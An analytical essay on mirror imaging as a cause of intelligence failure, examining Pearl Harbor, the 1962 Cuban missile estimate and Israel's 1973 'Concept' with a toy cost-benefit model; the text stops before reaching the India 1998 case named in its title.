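# Mirror Imaging and Intelligence Failure: Pearl Harbor, Cuba 1962, Yom Kippur 1973 and India 1998

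## What is mirror imaging, and did it blind Washington before Pearl Harbor?

Mirror imaging is the error of predicting what an adversary will do from one's own values, beliefs or practice instead of from evidence about the adversary. The analyst works out what he would do in the other government's place and reports that as a forecast. Writers on intelligence commonly blame mirror imaging for four surprises: Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Soviet deployment of nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973, and India's nuclear tests of May 1998. The charge is easy to make in hindsight. Whether it holds depends on what the analysts actually argued and on whether another explanation accounts for the mistake as well or better.

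Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles for CIA analysts, treats mirror imaging as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. An analyst who does not know how the other side reasons assumes that it will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. In 1977, for example, evidence appeared of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many American intelligence officers, especially those who knew least about the country, tended to dismiss it because Pretoria had no enemy against which a nuclear weapon would be useful. They were judging South Africa's interests from an American viewpoint, when the forecast depended on how Pretoria saw them. Heuer accepts that analysts sometimes have nothing better to go on, but says they should then put little confidence in the result. More recently, Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army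 War College study, applies the idea to the United States and China, each of which reads the other's actions as expansionist and escalatory.

Several other things can lead to the same wrong forecast. The rational-actor assumption is the premise that the adversary weighs costs and benefits. Forecasting a government's conduct is hard without it, and it becomes mirror imaging only when the costs and benefits are the analyst's own. An argument from precedent predicts that an adversary will act as it has before. It can fail badly, but it starts from the adversary's record. A stereotype is a fixed picture of another people as different from oneself, held against the evidence. It is nearly the reverse of mirror imaging, because the analyst sees too much difference instead of too little. Denial and deception are the adversary's efforts to hide what it is doing and to plant false beliefs about it,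 and an analyst fooled by a skilled enemy may still have reasoned well.

The test in every case is therefore whether the analysts based their forecast on their own values, beliefs or practice. If they did, they were mirror imaging, even if the forecast turned out to be right. Analysts who relied on evidence about the adversary and were wrong made a different mistake. The test is hard to apply because people seldom write down where their assumptions came from, and an analyst can conclude that "it would make no sense for them" after years of studying the adversary or without studying it at all.

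### An illustrative calculation

The numbers here are invented, purely to illustrate the point. Suppose an adversary is considering a gamble such as a war. Let p be its chance of success, G the gain from success, L the loss from failure, and S the value of not acting. The adversary acts if

pG − (1 − p)L > S.

If p = 0.3, G = 10 and L = 20, the gamble is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11. Going ahead looks absurd if the adversary would lose nothing by holding back (S = 0). With the same military odds, it is the better of two bad choices if holding back means slow ruin (say S = −15). The condition for going ahead can also be written as p > (S + L)/(G + L). The adversary needs a chance of success above two in three when S = 0, but only above one in six when S = −15.

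The inequality by itself is just the rational-actor assumption. Mirror imaging can enter through any of the values an analyst assigns to its terms. He projects into p when he judges the enemy's odds by what his own forces could manage, and into G when he values a conquest, or a point of national honour, at what it would be worth to his own government. With S at 0, the gamble above becomes attractive once G passes about 47. Governments also differ in how much death and ruin they will tolerate, so he can make the same error with L, and an L below about 4.3 would also make the gamble attractive. He gets S wrong when he assumes that the adversary can live with the status quo because he can.

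A wrong estimate does not prove mirror imaging, since poor information or good deception could also explain it. A useful symptom, according to Heuer, is that foreign behaviour looks "irrational" to analysts, which often means they have projected American values onto people who were following a logic of their own.

### Signals and noise

On 7 December 1941, aircraft and submarines from a Japanese fleet attacked American warships and bases in Hawaii. Nobody in the American defence establishment had suspected that the fleet was there. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) reconstructs what officials could have known beforehand, drawing mainly on the 39-volume record of the congressional inquiry. Roberta Wohlstetter was a historian at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. Her 1965 essay comparing Pearl Harbor with Cuba appears in the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimates* (1967),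 a volume for training intelligence officers.

Washington had a great deal of information. The best of it was MAGIC, the messages Americans decoded after breaking Japan's top-priority diplomatic code. A decoding machine devised by an Army cryptographer generally let them read a message before its intended Japanese recipient did. They had not broken any military code, but the Navy could locate Japanese ships and infer their types by tracking call signs in radio traffic, without reading the messages. Observers in the ports of China and Southeast Asia reported by radio, and the British passed on leads. In Tokyo, the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, had what Wohlstetter considered a very sound estimate of Japanese character and diplomacy.

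She explains the failure by distinguishing signals from noise. A signal is evidence that points to the coming action or to the adversary's intention to take it. Noise is the surrounding irrelevant or inconsistent evidence that points elsewhere. After the event, the signals stand out because people have forgotten the noise. Beforehand, evidence of an attack on Hawaii competed with evidence of a Japanese move south or into Siberia, and with a mass of reports from the war in Europe.

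False alarms made this worse. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, by L. B. Kirkpatrick, notes three earlier alerts in 1941, on 17 June, 25 July and 16 October. In the week before the attack, the staff of Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, checked seven reports of Japanese submarines near Pearl Harbor and found them all false. Admiral Harold Stark, the Navy's chief in Washington, used the phrase "cry wolf" when deciding to send Kimmel no more warnings.

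The sources also had physical limits. A MAGIC message had to reach Washington from an intercept station, wait to be assigned a priority, and then be decoded, translated and delivered. The longest delay between interception and translation in the congressional record was 54 days. Very few officials saw the translations, and those who did saw them only briefly. Each assumed that the others had drawn the same conclusions. Radio-traffic analysis failed just before the attack because the Japanese changed their call signs on 1 November and again on 1 December, and the Navy had not worked out the new ones by the 7th.

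American intelligence missed two improvements in Japanese equipment because they were only weeks old. Japan had fitted fins to its torpedoes so that they would run in the shallow water of Pearl Harbor, and it had extended the combat radius of the Zero fighter to 500 miles, enough to cover an attack on the Philippines from Formosa. Meanwhile, the Japanese gave large numbers of sailors shore leave, strengthened their garrisons on the northern border of Manchuria to suggest a move against the Soviet Union, issued false war plans to their own commanders, and kept negotiating. The U.S. Navy accidentally helped them by sending trans-Pacific shipping south through the Torres Strait to avoid incidents, which removed any merchant ship that might have sighted the Japanese task force.

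Very little in this account is mirror imaging. An American who understood the Japanese cabinet perfectly would still have had to wait for translations, lost track of the call signs and not known about the torpedo fins.

On 27 November 1941, the Navy Department told its commanders to treat its message as a war warning and to expect an aggressive Japanese move within days, according to the text reproduced in George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings*. It expected a landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo. The Philippines were American territory, so the department had not ruled out war with the United States. It based its forecast on evidence about the adversary, namely the number and equipment of Japanese troops and the organisation of Japanese naval task forces, and the forecast was largely correct. It anticipated a good part of Japan's main campaign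 but missed the raid on Pearl Harbor, which *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) describes as a flanking raid in support of that campaign, the conquest of Malaya, Singapore, the Dutch East Indies and the Philippines.

### The war that Japan could not win

Washington's disbelief that Japan would start a war it could not expect to win is the one part of the story that resembles mirror imaging. Wohlstetter gives it a modest place and puts the main weight on the excess of irrelevant signals. In the passages of her last chapter that the CIA review quotes, Japan's "ability to accept very high risks" is one of several things about which American officials lacked accurate knowledge, along with the full list of targets and the hour of the attack. In a short paragraph near the end of her essay in the CIA volume, she writes that Americans underestimated the risks Japan would run and that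 the Japanese underestimated the American willingness to respond. The essay never uses the phrase "mirror imaging." Underestimating an enemy's appetite for risk is not necessarily mirror imaging, because officials might have projected their own caution onto Tokyo or might simply have known too little about it.

The evidence for projection comes mostly from policymakers. Record quotes Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, who said before the attack that "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the Japanese would "have the good sense" to stay out of such a war. Record finds this conviction widespread in the Roosevelt administration until the last months of 1941.

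Japan's leaders saw a different choice. In July 1941 Japan occupied southern French Indochina, and the United States responded with an embargo that cut off 80 per cent of Japan's oil. Washington would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from Indochina and China. American officials saw withdrawal as a return to acceptable international conduct, but Tokyo believed it would mean giving up the empire and any claim to be a great power, while enduring the embargo would mean economic suffocation. The Japanese also believed that every month of delay worsened their prospects. They gave themselves little chance in a long war, but hoped to exhaust the Americans' will to fight by drawing them into a bloody island-by-island campaign. BU Today's *POV* (2016) likewise argues that Japan's leaders knew the United States was far stronger in a long war but could not conceive of retreat.

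In terms of the illustrative calculation, Washington and Tokyo disagreed more about S than about p. Acheson judged the gamble much as Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, Japan's fleet commander, did. Yamamoto had predicted in 1940 that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times, and less than three months before the attack he concluded, "We must not start a war with so little chance of success." Some of his colleagues put p higher because they thought Americans too soft and divided to fight to the end. Wohlstetter, whom Record quotes, called the expectation of a short struggle the most unreal of Japan's assumptions. The larger disagreement, over S, arose because Acheson and Stimson reasoned as if the prospect of disaster were enough to rule out war, which is true only if peace is tolerable.

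It is reasonable to infer that both men judged the value of peace to Japan by American standards, but this remains an inference. Neither man's remark includes an estimate of how much the embargo would harm Japan. Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, recounts how lower-level officials turned an order by Roosevelt into a full embargo that stopped the oil. Roosevelt had learned by then that forbearance only encouraged the Japanese army. He drew that lesson from Japan's past conduct, so by the test it is not mirror imaging.

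The U.S. Naval Institute's *Remember Pearl Harbor* instead blames American strategy, above all a misconceived plan to deter Japan with bombers based in the Philippines, and rejects the idea that the country was asleep. Mirror imaging may still have played a part. The plan depended on predicting what Japan's leaders would fear, and the American planners may have based that prediction on what they themselves would have feared.

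Washington had better evidence, and had it in time, which strengthens the case for projection. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram that arrived on 30 August, Grew urged his superiors to understand the incentives behind Japanese policy. On 3 November he warned them against misjudging Japan's capacity to rush into a "suicidal struggle" with the United States. In the text that the State Department published, he added that "Japanese sanity cannot be measured by American standards of logic", which is a warning against mirror imaging, though he did not use the term. Two weeks later he advised Washington to guard against sudden attacks outside the China theatre, and not to rely on the embassy for notice of them, because Japanese controls were too tight.

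According to Time, he had even reported talk in Tokyo early in the year of a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor. That message passed on a rumour, ten months before the attack, and it stands out mainly in hindsight. The November telegrams matter more. Officials who still thought war inconceivable after reading them were trusting their own sense of what was reasonable over the judgment of their best-placed observer. By the end of that month, though, the Navy Department no longer thought war inconceivable. Mirror imaging may well explain why Washington did not expect an oil embargo to drive Japan to war, but it does much less to explain why nobody was looking for aircraft carriers north of Hawaii.

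### An enemy thought incapable

A. R. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, a CIA article that shares its main title with Wohlstetter's book, traces the surprise instead to a faulty stereotype of the Japanese. Americans believed that Japan might wish them harm but could not do them serious harm, and that Japan knew this. Northridge describes three popular fables: that the Japanese could only imitate, so their weapons were copies of Western ones; that their industry could not make anything durable; and that their eyesight and reflexes were too poor for flying or bombing. In one widely believed story, British intelligence planted faulty blueprints for Japanese spies to steal, and Japan's new battleships capsized on launching as a result.

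The evidence showed that Japan was a capable military power, and much of it was in plain view. Foreign attachés had watched the Japanese army fight in China since 1937. They admired its infantry, its accurate artillery, its skill in recovering from near-disaster around Shanghai, and its ability to move large forces over difficult country. They also admired the power of its air force. The navy was harder to judge, but Japan built and ran a merchant fleet as good as any other country's. Northridge concludes that the gap between the image of Japan and the reality was enormous.

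His case is vivid but relies a good deal on memory and public opinion. He recalls crossing the Pacific in 1938 with American tourists whose cheap, well-run tour of Japan had left them unwilling to hear about the massacre at Nanking. He cites a professor who predicted on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend, with a diversionary raid on Hawaii, but a lucky or gifted forecaster can nearly always be found afterwards. He also cites a Midwestern colloquium of experts who agreed that war in the Pacific was unlikely. Only one of his examples is an official estimate, a military intelligence paper from about the same time. The paper discussed the possibility of Japanese cruisers raiding merchant ships in the Gulf of Panama but did not mention surface ships approaching Hawaii. That fits his thesis, but it also fits what Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to Wohlstetter, called a "poverty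 of expectations", a preoccupation with familiar dangers that can occur without contempt for the enemy.

Many Americans regarded the Japanese as inferior and also expected them to reason like officials in Washington, though the two beliefs seem hard to reconcile. The historian David Kahn, whom Record quotes, attributes the disbelief to "American racism and rationalism" together. The two attitudes affected different terms in the same calculation and reinforced each other. The stereotype lowered p, because Americans assumed the Japanese could not fight a modern war. Mirror imaging kept S high, because they assumed any sensible government would accept the American terms and go back to trading.

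Underrating Japanese skill and misreading Japanese motives would have needed different corrections, however. An official who believed every attaché's report would have thought better of Japan's forces but might still have considered the war senseless, as Yamamoto did with far better knowledge of those forces. An official who believed Grew would have expected war but might still have thought Japan incapable of attacking Hawaii. The Navy Department's position on 27 November was close to the second, which suggests that underrating Japanese skill had more to do with the surprise at Pearl Harbor itself, and misreading motives more to do with the events that led to war.

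Northridge thought his thesis was close to Grew's remark about Japanese sanity, but the two differ. Grew was warning against assuming that the Japanese would think like Americans. Taken too literally, his remark becomes a stereotype of a nation beyond the reach of logic, like the one a New York congressman voiced after the attack when he called the Japanese "stark, raving mad". *The Failure of Imagination*, an essay that compares Japan's decision with the later American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, more accurately describes a rationale that was logical and informed except for some spectacularly wrong assumptions. It argues that people who refuse to see foreigners as rational also fail to see what their own actions will provoke.

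The stereotype and the mirror image are almost impossible to separate in American thinking about Japanese torpedoes. Wohlstetter's essay in the CIA volume lists, among the critical American assumptions of 1941, that the Japanese could not launch torpedoes in shallow water any better than the Americans could. The Americans had judged what Japan could do by their own navy's practice, which is mirror imaging by the strict definition. They had also treated that practice as the upper limit, which was easier for people who believed that the Japanese could only copy.

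## Why did American estimators judge that Soviet missiles would not go to Cuba?

In 1941 many American officials doubted that Japan would take an enormous risk. In September 1962 the American intelligence agencies made a similar judgment about the Soviet Union, and this time they wrote down their reasons. Fidel Castro's communist government in Cuba was allied with Moscow and had defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. From mid-July 1962 Soviet ships brought arms to the island on an unprecedented scale. On 19 September the United States Intelligence Board, on which the heads of the agencies sat, approved Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) 85-3-62, *The Military Buildup in Cuba*. National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), and the special ones on pressing questions, are the agreed written judgments of all the agencies. In this one they judged that the Soviet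 Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, but the first missiles had probably landed already. On 14 October a U-2 high-altitude reconnaissance plane photographed a missile site near San Cristóbal in western Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy learned of it two days later.

### The argument of the estimate

In conclusions printed in *CIA Documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* (McAuliffe, 1992), the estimators reasoned that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political advantage, so the main purpose of the buildup was to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. They believed the Soviets saw that an offensive base might provoke American intervention "and thus defeat their present purpose". They thought Moscow might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles if it expected no American military reaction. Medium- and intermediate-range ballistic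 missiles would bring it considerable military advantage, but the estimators thought even a submarine base was more likely, because installing the missiles would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

The estimators were less dismissive in the body of the paper, which the CIA officer Richard Lehman quotes at length in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (1962), a post-mortem written a month after the discovery. They acknowledged that missiles in Cuba could supplement the small number of intercontinental missiles in the Soviet Union, and that Moscow might think defying the United States in this way would be worth a good deal "if they could get away with it". But the Soviets had not installed such missiles even in their satellite countries, and they hoped to win Latin America by political action instead of conquest. The Soviets would also "almost certainly estimate" that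 a missile base would provoke a dangerous American reaction. Amy Zegart, in an essay for the Hoover Institution (2012), adds from the same text that the missiles would be hard to command and control and that a base would need conspicuously more Soviet personnel.

The estimators seem to have given the most weight to the expected American reaction. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, which summarises the draft, describes the missiles as unlikely, unless Soviet policy changed radically, because of the risk of American intervention.

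The agencies had reached much the same judgment three times that year. In January, in an estimate excerpted in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, they called Soviet bases in the Caribbean "unlikely for some time to come". In March they thought Moscow would almost certainly not send its own forces to save Castro. On 1 August, in *National Intelligence Estimate No. 85–2–62, August 1* (Office of the Historian, 1962), they judged it almost certain that Moscow would never choose to endanger itself to protect Cuba. By then the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had decided to send the missiles. The estimators had therefore concluded that Moscow was cautious before they had any sign of the buildup, and in September they interpreted the new shipments to fit that view.

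### McCone's dissent

John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed. According to Lehman, McCone told a meeting on 10 August that the United States must face the possibility of medium-range missiles in Cuba, which Moscow could justify by pointing to American missiles in Italy and Turkey. He raised it again on 21 August and briefed Kennedy the next day. In September he argued by cable from his honeymoon on the French Riviera. He found it difficult to "rationalize extensive costly defenses" in Cuba unless they were there to stop American planes from seeing something else. On 20 September, after receiving the estimate's conclusions, he objected to its sentence on Soviet risk-taking. In the cable published as the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, he suggested that a base would give Moscow a strong trading position in every other critical area, and that Moscow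 might take "an unexpected risk" to get one.

McCone was right, but he had little more evidence than the estimators. Moscow was already supplying anti-aircraft missiles to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq, so their arrival in Cuba did not by itself point to nuclear weapons. Like the estimators, he assumed that Moscow was a rational actor. But he looked for a gain (G in the earlier cost-benefit example) large enough to make the gamble worthwhile for Moscow, while they did not look beyond the size of the risk. He may have been mirror imaging when he judged the anti-aircraft missiles too expensive to make sense on their own, since he did not say by whose standard.

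### Kent's defence

Sherman Kent, the historian who headed the Board of National Estimates, answered the critics in a classified article, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He admitted that the estimate was wrong but denied that his staff had mishandled the evidence. The CIA's inspector general had reviewed more than a thousand reports from the six months before 14 October and found eight that could relate to the missiles. Kent thought that at most three of them "should have stopped the clock", and none of the three had arrived by 19 September.

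The chronology Lehman assembled supports him. Two sightings of convoys, on 12 and 17 September, led analysts to San Cristóbal. The CIA circulated the first report on 21 September and received the second on the 27th. Photographs could not have shown missile equipment at the site before the 17th.

Kent explains that the estimators had no direct evidence, so they reviewed how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in other dangerous moments of the Cold War. They also considered how angry Americans were about Castro and "estimated that the Soviets must be aware of these American attitudes". It then seemed out of the question that Moscow would risk sending missiles to Cuba, of all places.

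Some critics said that the estimators should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes. Kent thought they needed this advice as little as pastry cooks need to be told about wheat flour. Intelligence agencies hire people who have studied a country for years so that they can think as its leaders do, and his Soviet experts had tried to. He had no faith in red teams, groups told to think and act as the adversary would. One intelligence service had set up a mock Kremlin staff that included former Communists, and it soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions that, he says, no actual Soviet leader would have considered. The anecdote is a fair warning against imitating a doctrine instead of particular leaders. But a red team with a narrower task, such as finding a way to get missiles into Cuba without a war, might have been useful, because the estimators apparently never worked out how Moscow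 might hope to do that.

Kent also appeals to the record, saying without giving a tally that national estimates had correctly predicted another government's actions in hundreds of cases. Such forecasts succeed, he says, when the foreign leader is sane, has to discuss his decision with advisers, knows his country's traditional interests and is well informed. When a leader departs violently from his normal course, estimators will probably miss it. This admission weakens the appeal to the record, since a forecaster who always predicts continuity will usually be right but will miss the changes that matter most. Kent argues more convincingly against assuming the worst every time to avoid such misses, because readers would either stop listening or take fright and choose a bad policy.

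He concludes that the mistake was Khrushchev's. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," he writes. The American reaction in October confirmed that sending the missiles had been a mistake, which he calls a kind of "ex post facto validation" of the estimate.

The outcome of the crisis does little to validate the estimate. The estimators had argued that Moscow would hold back because it knew the United States would react dangerously. The events of October showed that they understood their own country, but their task was to forecast what the Soviet Union would do, and they got that wrong. Fred Greene, in an essay in the CIA training volume, defends them much as Kent does, arguing that they thought the move would be foolish and it was. But governments do foolish things, so judging a move foolish does not settle whether a government will make it. Historians have also become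 less certain that the crisis was a simple Soviet defeat. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes the current view that it was a dangerous draw, reached through compromise and good luck.

### Projection and precedent

In *The Perils of Analysis*, Michael Douglas Smith (2007) replies to Kent in the same CIA journal. He accepts that the estimators knew about mirror imaging and tried to avoid it, but argues that they still modeled a Soviet leader as "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion and its pressure on policymakers. Smith finds no indication that anyone had checked whether Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. He thinks the estimators should have stated the assumption and qualified their forecast accordingly.

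Kent's own article offers support for Smith. Kent assumes that a foreign leader is well informed because his embassies have reported what he needs to know and he has "read and pondered". Yet he describes a Soviet government in which none of this was certain. Its intelligence officers valued stolen documents above open research, and some could send unevaluated reports straight to Khrushchev. Kent suspects that Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, described the American mood accurately and that Moscow took little notice because the information was not secret. He came to these doubts only afterwards. In September 1962 his staff had assumed that information reached Soviet leaders, and influenced them, much as it would in a Western government.

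Smith's criticism is too broad, however. The estimators had evidence that Moscow knew Americans were hostile to Castro. Kennedy had publicly warned against offensive weapons in Cuba on 4 and 13 September, and on 11 September the Soviet news agency TASS complained that Congress and the American press were calling for an attack on the island. The estimators themselves attributed the buildup to Soviet fear of an American invasion. But they lacked evidence that a government expecting an invasion would see nuclear missiles as a provocation rather than as protection. Kent concedes that they did not consider whether Moscow might use long-range missiles to "raise the deterrent still higher". The case for mirror imaging is strongest here, because the estimators assumed that the Soviets would draw the same conclusion as an American.

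The rest of the estimate relied on precedent, or at least on observed Soviet policy: past caution, the absence of missiles from the satellites and a preference for political action in Latin America. These arguments failed partly because the record was incomplete. Zegart points out that the Soviets had briefly deployed nuclear missiles to East Germany in 1959. A January 1961 memorandum to the secretary of state reported an intelligence working group's conclusion that as many as 200 medium-range missiles might have been moved there since 1958. The September estimators did not mention this, and on 22 October Kennedy was still telling his advisers that Moscow had never placed such weapons outside its own territory.

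Soviet conduct in Indonesia was a more recent warning. In the summer of 1962, Indonesia was close to war with the Netherlands over West New Guinea. Lehman reports that Moscow sped up its arms deliveries and let Soviet personnel operate some of the weapons, and that six submarines with Soviet crews went on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. The Soviets thus risked a clash with an American ally over an interest that was not vital to them. Lehman grants that the danger was far smaller than in Cuba, but he faults the estimators for thinking in terms of older and slower aid programmes. They could have corrected this mistake by updating their knowledge of Soviet conduct, without any special insight into Soviet thinking.

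### What Khrushchev expected

Some Soviet records have since become available. The Cold War International History Project (2024) has published notes of the leadership's meetings during the crisis and the explanation of his motives that Khrushchev gave the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October 1962. In his survey of the scholarship, Morgan ranks two motives highest, defending Cuba and reducing the American lead in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own soil, and a base in Cuba would double or triple the number of warheads within range. He ranks Khrushchev's need for a success after failures at home and abroad lower, along with his resentment of the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Scholars have largely dropped the explanation that Kennedy's circle first suspected, a plan to trade the missiles for a Western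 withdrawal from Berlin, because Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis.

The estimators had therefore correctly identified one of Khrushchev's main purposes but misjudged what he would do to achieve it. Kent had speculated that Moscow thought American resolve was weakening after the Bay of Pigs and the building of the Berlin Wall. Smith, citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, replies that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared losing Cuba to it. Both explanations can be partly true. Morgan says that Khrushchev was more convinced than KGB analysts that the United States would invade Cuba, and that he also thought Kennedy young, inexperienced and likely to back down.

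Above all, Khrushchev counted on secrecy. He expected the missiles to be ready before Washington found them, and then to deter it from acting. Radchenko and Zubok, in *Blundering on the brink*, describe how General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, flew over Cuba in July 1962 and saw that there were too few palm trees to hide the weapons. According to Vandenbroeck, this news never reached Khrushchev. Lawrence Freedman, in a review of a book on the crisis, writes that nobody had seriously considered whether the deployment could stay secret. This would explain why, as a CIA (1964) study concluded, Moscow thought the venture carried only a low degree of risk. Khrushchev was weighing gains against losses, but, working from bad information, he put p, the chance of success in the earlier example, much higher than the estimators supposed.

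Khrushchev was also mirror imaging. He had put up with American missiles in Turkey, so he reasoned that Kennedy would have to put up with Soviet missiles in Cuba. Morgan calls this a false analogy that ignored Kennedy's fear of looking weak. Greene had already suggested in the CIA volume that each side wrongly assumed the other calculated as it did.

### Flights at an American pace

American assumptions also affected the search for evidence. In her 1965 essay in the CIA volume, Wohlstetter observes that officials apparently scheduled U-2 flights as if Soviet engineers would build at a pace that was rapid by American standards. Before September the planes flew about every two weeks, because nobody believed much could change in less time. Yet Soviet crews could move a medium-range missile to a new site and have it ready again in about six days. In one place the visible equipment increased by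 half between photographs taken less than 24 hours apart. Americans had judged what the adversary could do by their own practice, as they had with the Japanese torpedoes in 1941.

This does not explain most of the delay in finding the missiles. No flight covered San Cristóbal between 5 September and 14 October, and Lehman gives other reasons for that gap. A U-2 had flown over Soviet territory on 30 August, drawing loud protests, and another was lost over China on 8 September. On 10 September, worried about another incident, officials approved four flights that would avoid the known anti-aircraft sites. Bad weather then helped stretch the programme to 26 days.

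Senior officials also assumed that Moscow would bring in ballistic missiles only after completing the anti-aircraft defences. Even McCone suggested this order in his cable of 10 September. Americans may have been projecting their own idea of orderly planning, but Lehman does not record where the assumption came from. The missiles actually arrived before the defences were finished.

### Deception and organisation

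Smith notes that Kent never mentions Soviet deception. Wohlstetter describes how the Soviets excluded Cubans from the docks, kept troops below decks and moved equipment at night. On 11 September, TASS joked about Americans frightened by shipments of potatoes and tractors, and declared that the Soviet Union had no need to place its nuclear weapons in any other country. Khrushchev's government privately gave Kennedy similar assurances, which he and his staff believed. Deception helps to explain why the estimators had so little evidence, but not why they were confident that Moscow would expect a dangerous reaction, since they had reached that view months earlier.

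Zegart thinks the usual emphasis on signals and noise, and on errors of perception such as mirror imaging, has drawn attention away from organisation. McCone counted 3,500 reports of missiles from agents and refugees before the crisis. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later judged 35 of them, or 1 per cent, to be real indications of the deployment. McCone accepted only eight, and Kent at most three. Analysts also had good reason to doubt such reports, since Lehman found 211 reports of missile activity in the CIA's files from before 1962, all of them false or mistaken.

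Zegart argues that divisions between and within agencies, which scattered and delayed the signals, mattered more than the number of signals. CIA analysts withheld reports of offensive weapons from their publications while they waited for photographic confirmation, and they had no systematic way to learn whether anyone was acting on their requests. Lehman describes the same barriers and adds that senior officials had restricted publication to prevent leaks. But he calculates that without the restrictions Kennedy might have heard of suspicious activity at San Cristóbal only slightly more than a week sooner. All of this happened too late to affect the estimate.

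Zegart's argument about consistency applies more directly to the estimate. Changing an agreed judgment meant persuading every agency to abandon what it had signed before, with a congressional election weeks away and the President already assuring the public that the buildup was defensive. McCone never entered a dissent in the estimate, and Zegart suggests that a process built to move from evidence to judgment had no place for a hunch. This is plausible, though her evidence is mostly circumstantial. Lehman found no major disagreement during the drafting, which suggests that the agencies shared the belief and needed little pressure to agree. Organisational habit can better explain why they kept to their view of Soviet caution in September than why they held it in January.

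Their estimate of Soviet personnel was more clearly a failure of information. They had reasoned that a missile base would need conspicuously more Soviet troops, and they put the number in Cuba at about 4,000. Zegart, using figures from Soviet archives, gives the actual number as 41,900. The additional troops they expected to see were there, but American intelligence did not learn the full size of the force for another 25 years.

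## Was Israel's 1973 "Concept" a case of mirror imaging?

Unlike the American estimators of 1962, who knew very little about what Soviet leaders were thinking, Israel in 1973 had an agent close to the Egyptian president and a copy of Egypt's plan of attack, yet it was still surprised by the war. At 2 p.m. on 6 October, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, Egyptian infantry began crossing the Suez Canal into Sinai while Syrian tanks advanced on the Golan Heights. Israel had captured both territories in the Six-Day War of June 1967. It had about 450 soldiers in the forts along the canal, and 177 tanks on the Golan facing 1,400 Syrian ones. Israel recovered and won militarily in 19 days, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died.

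### The Concept and the signs of war

In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974), a government inquiry led by Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat, put most of the blame on the director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, and his head of research, Aryeh Shalev, for clinging to what Israelis came to call the Concept. This was a pair of assumptions about when the Arab states would fight. The first was that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, especially at the main airfields, and paralyse the Israeli air force. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Together, they implied that neither country would go to war while Egypt lacked the aircraft.

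By late September there was a good deal of evidence against this. Bruce Riedel's Brookings essay *Enigma* describes how King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel on 25 September and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would join in. By 3 October Israeli photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the front, up from 250 in May, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, up from two. Egypt had called up reserves, cancelled leave and moved ammunition to the canal.

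Zeira's officers had an innocent explanation for each front. Israeli pilots had shot down 13 Syrian fighters on 13 September, so the officers assumed Syria was afraid of another attack. They believed Egypt was holding an exercise, because its newspapers had announced one for 1 to 7 October and it had held similar ones before. Each explanation was plausible, but both had to be true in the same week, and the Agranat Commission observed that the forces were larger than any the Arabs had deployed before. On 5 October Soviet aircraft began evacuating the families of Soviet advisers, which an Egyptian exercise could not explain. Military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low in a 43-paragraph appraisal that day.

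A false alarm in the spring had strengthened its confidence. In April Israel's best agent in Egypt warned that war would begin in mid-May. Zeira and Shalev told the cabinet that this was very unlikely, the army called up some reserves anyway, and no attack came. The episode made later warnings easier to ignore and raised the standing of the men who had dismissed the first one. On 3 October Shalev reminded Meir that they had been right in May. But the absence of an attack in May was weak evidence for the Concept. Egypt left artillery, bridging equipment and anti-aircraft missiles near the canal after its spring exercise. And the Israeli journalist Amir Oren points out that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt could always call off an attack if Israel mobilised, and try again later (Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War*).

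### Evidence from Cairo

The agent was Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor, Gamal Abdel Nasser. He had volunteered to spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London around the end of 1969. According to Brookings, he reported that Sadat would not attack until he had Arab partners, long-range bombers to hit Israeli airfields and Scud missiles to threaten Tel Aviv. Marwan also handed over scores of secret Egyptian documents. Oren likewise says the Concept came from Egyptian papers and discussions that Marwan passed on, and that Israeli analysts only endorsed it. Zeira later decided that Marwan was a double agent who had fed Israel a false idea, but the Mossad reviewed the case repeatedly and concluded he was genuine.

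The core of the Concept was based on evidence about the adversary, so by the test for mirror imaging it does not qualify. Israeli intelligence had learned what Egypt's leaders thought they needed before they could fight, and its forecasts were correct for several years.

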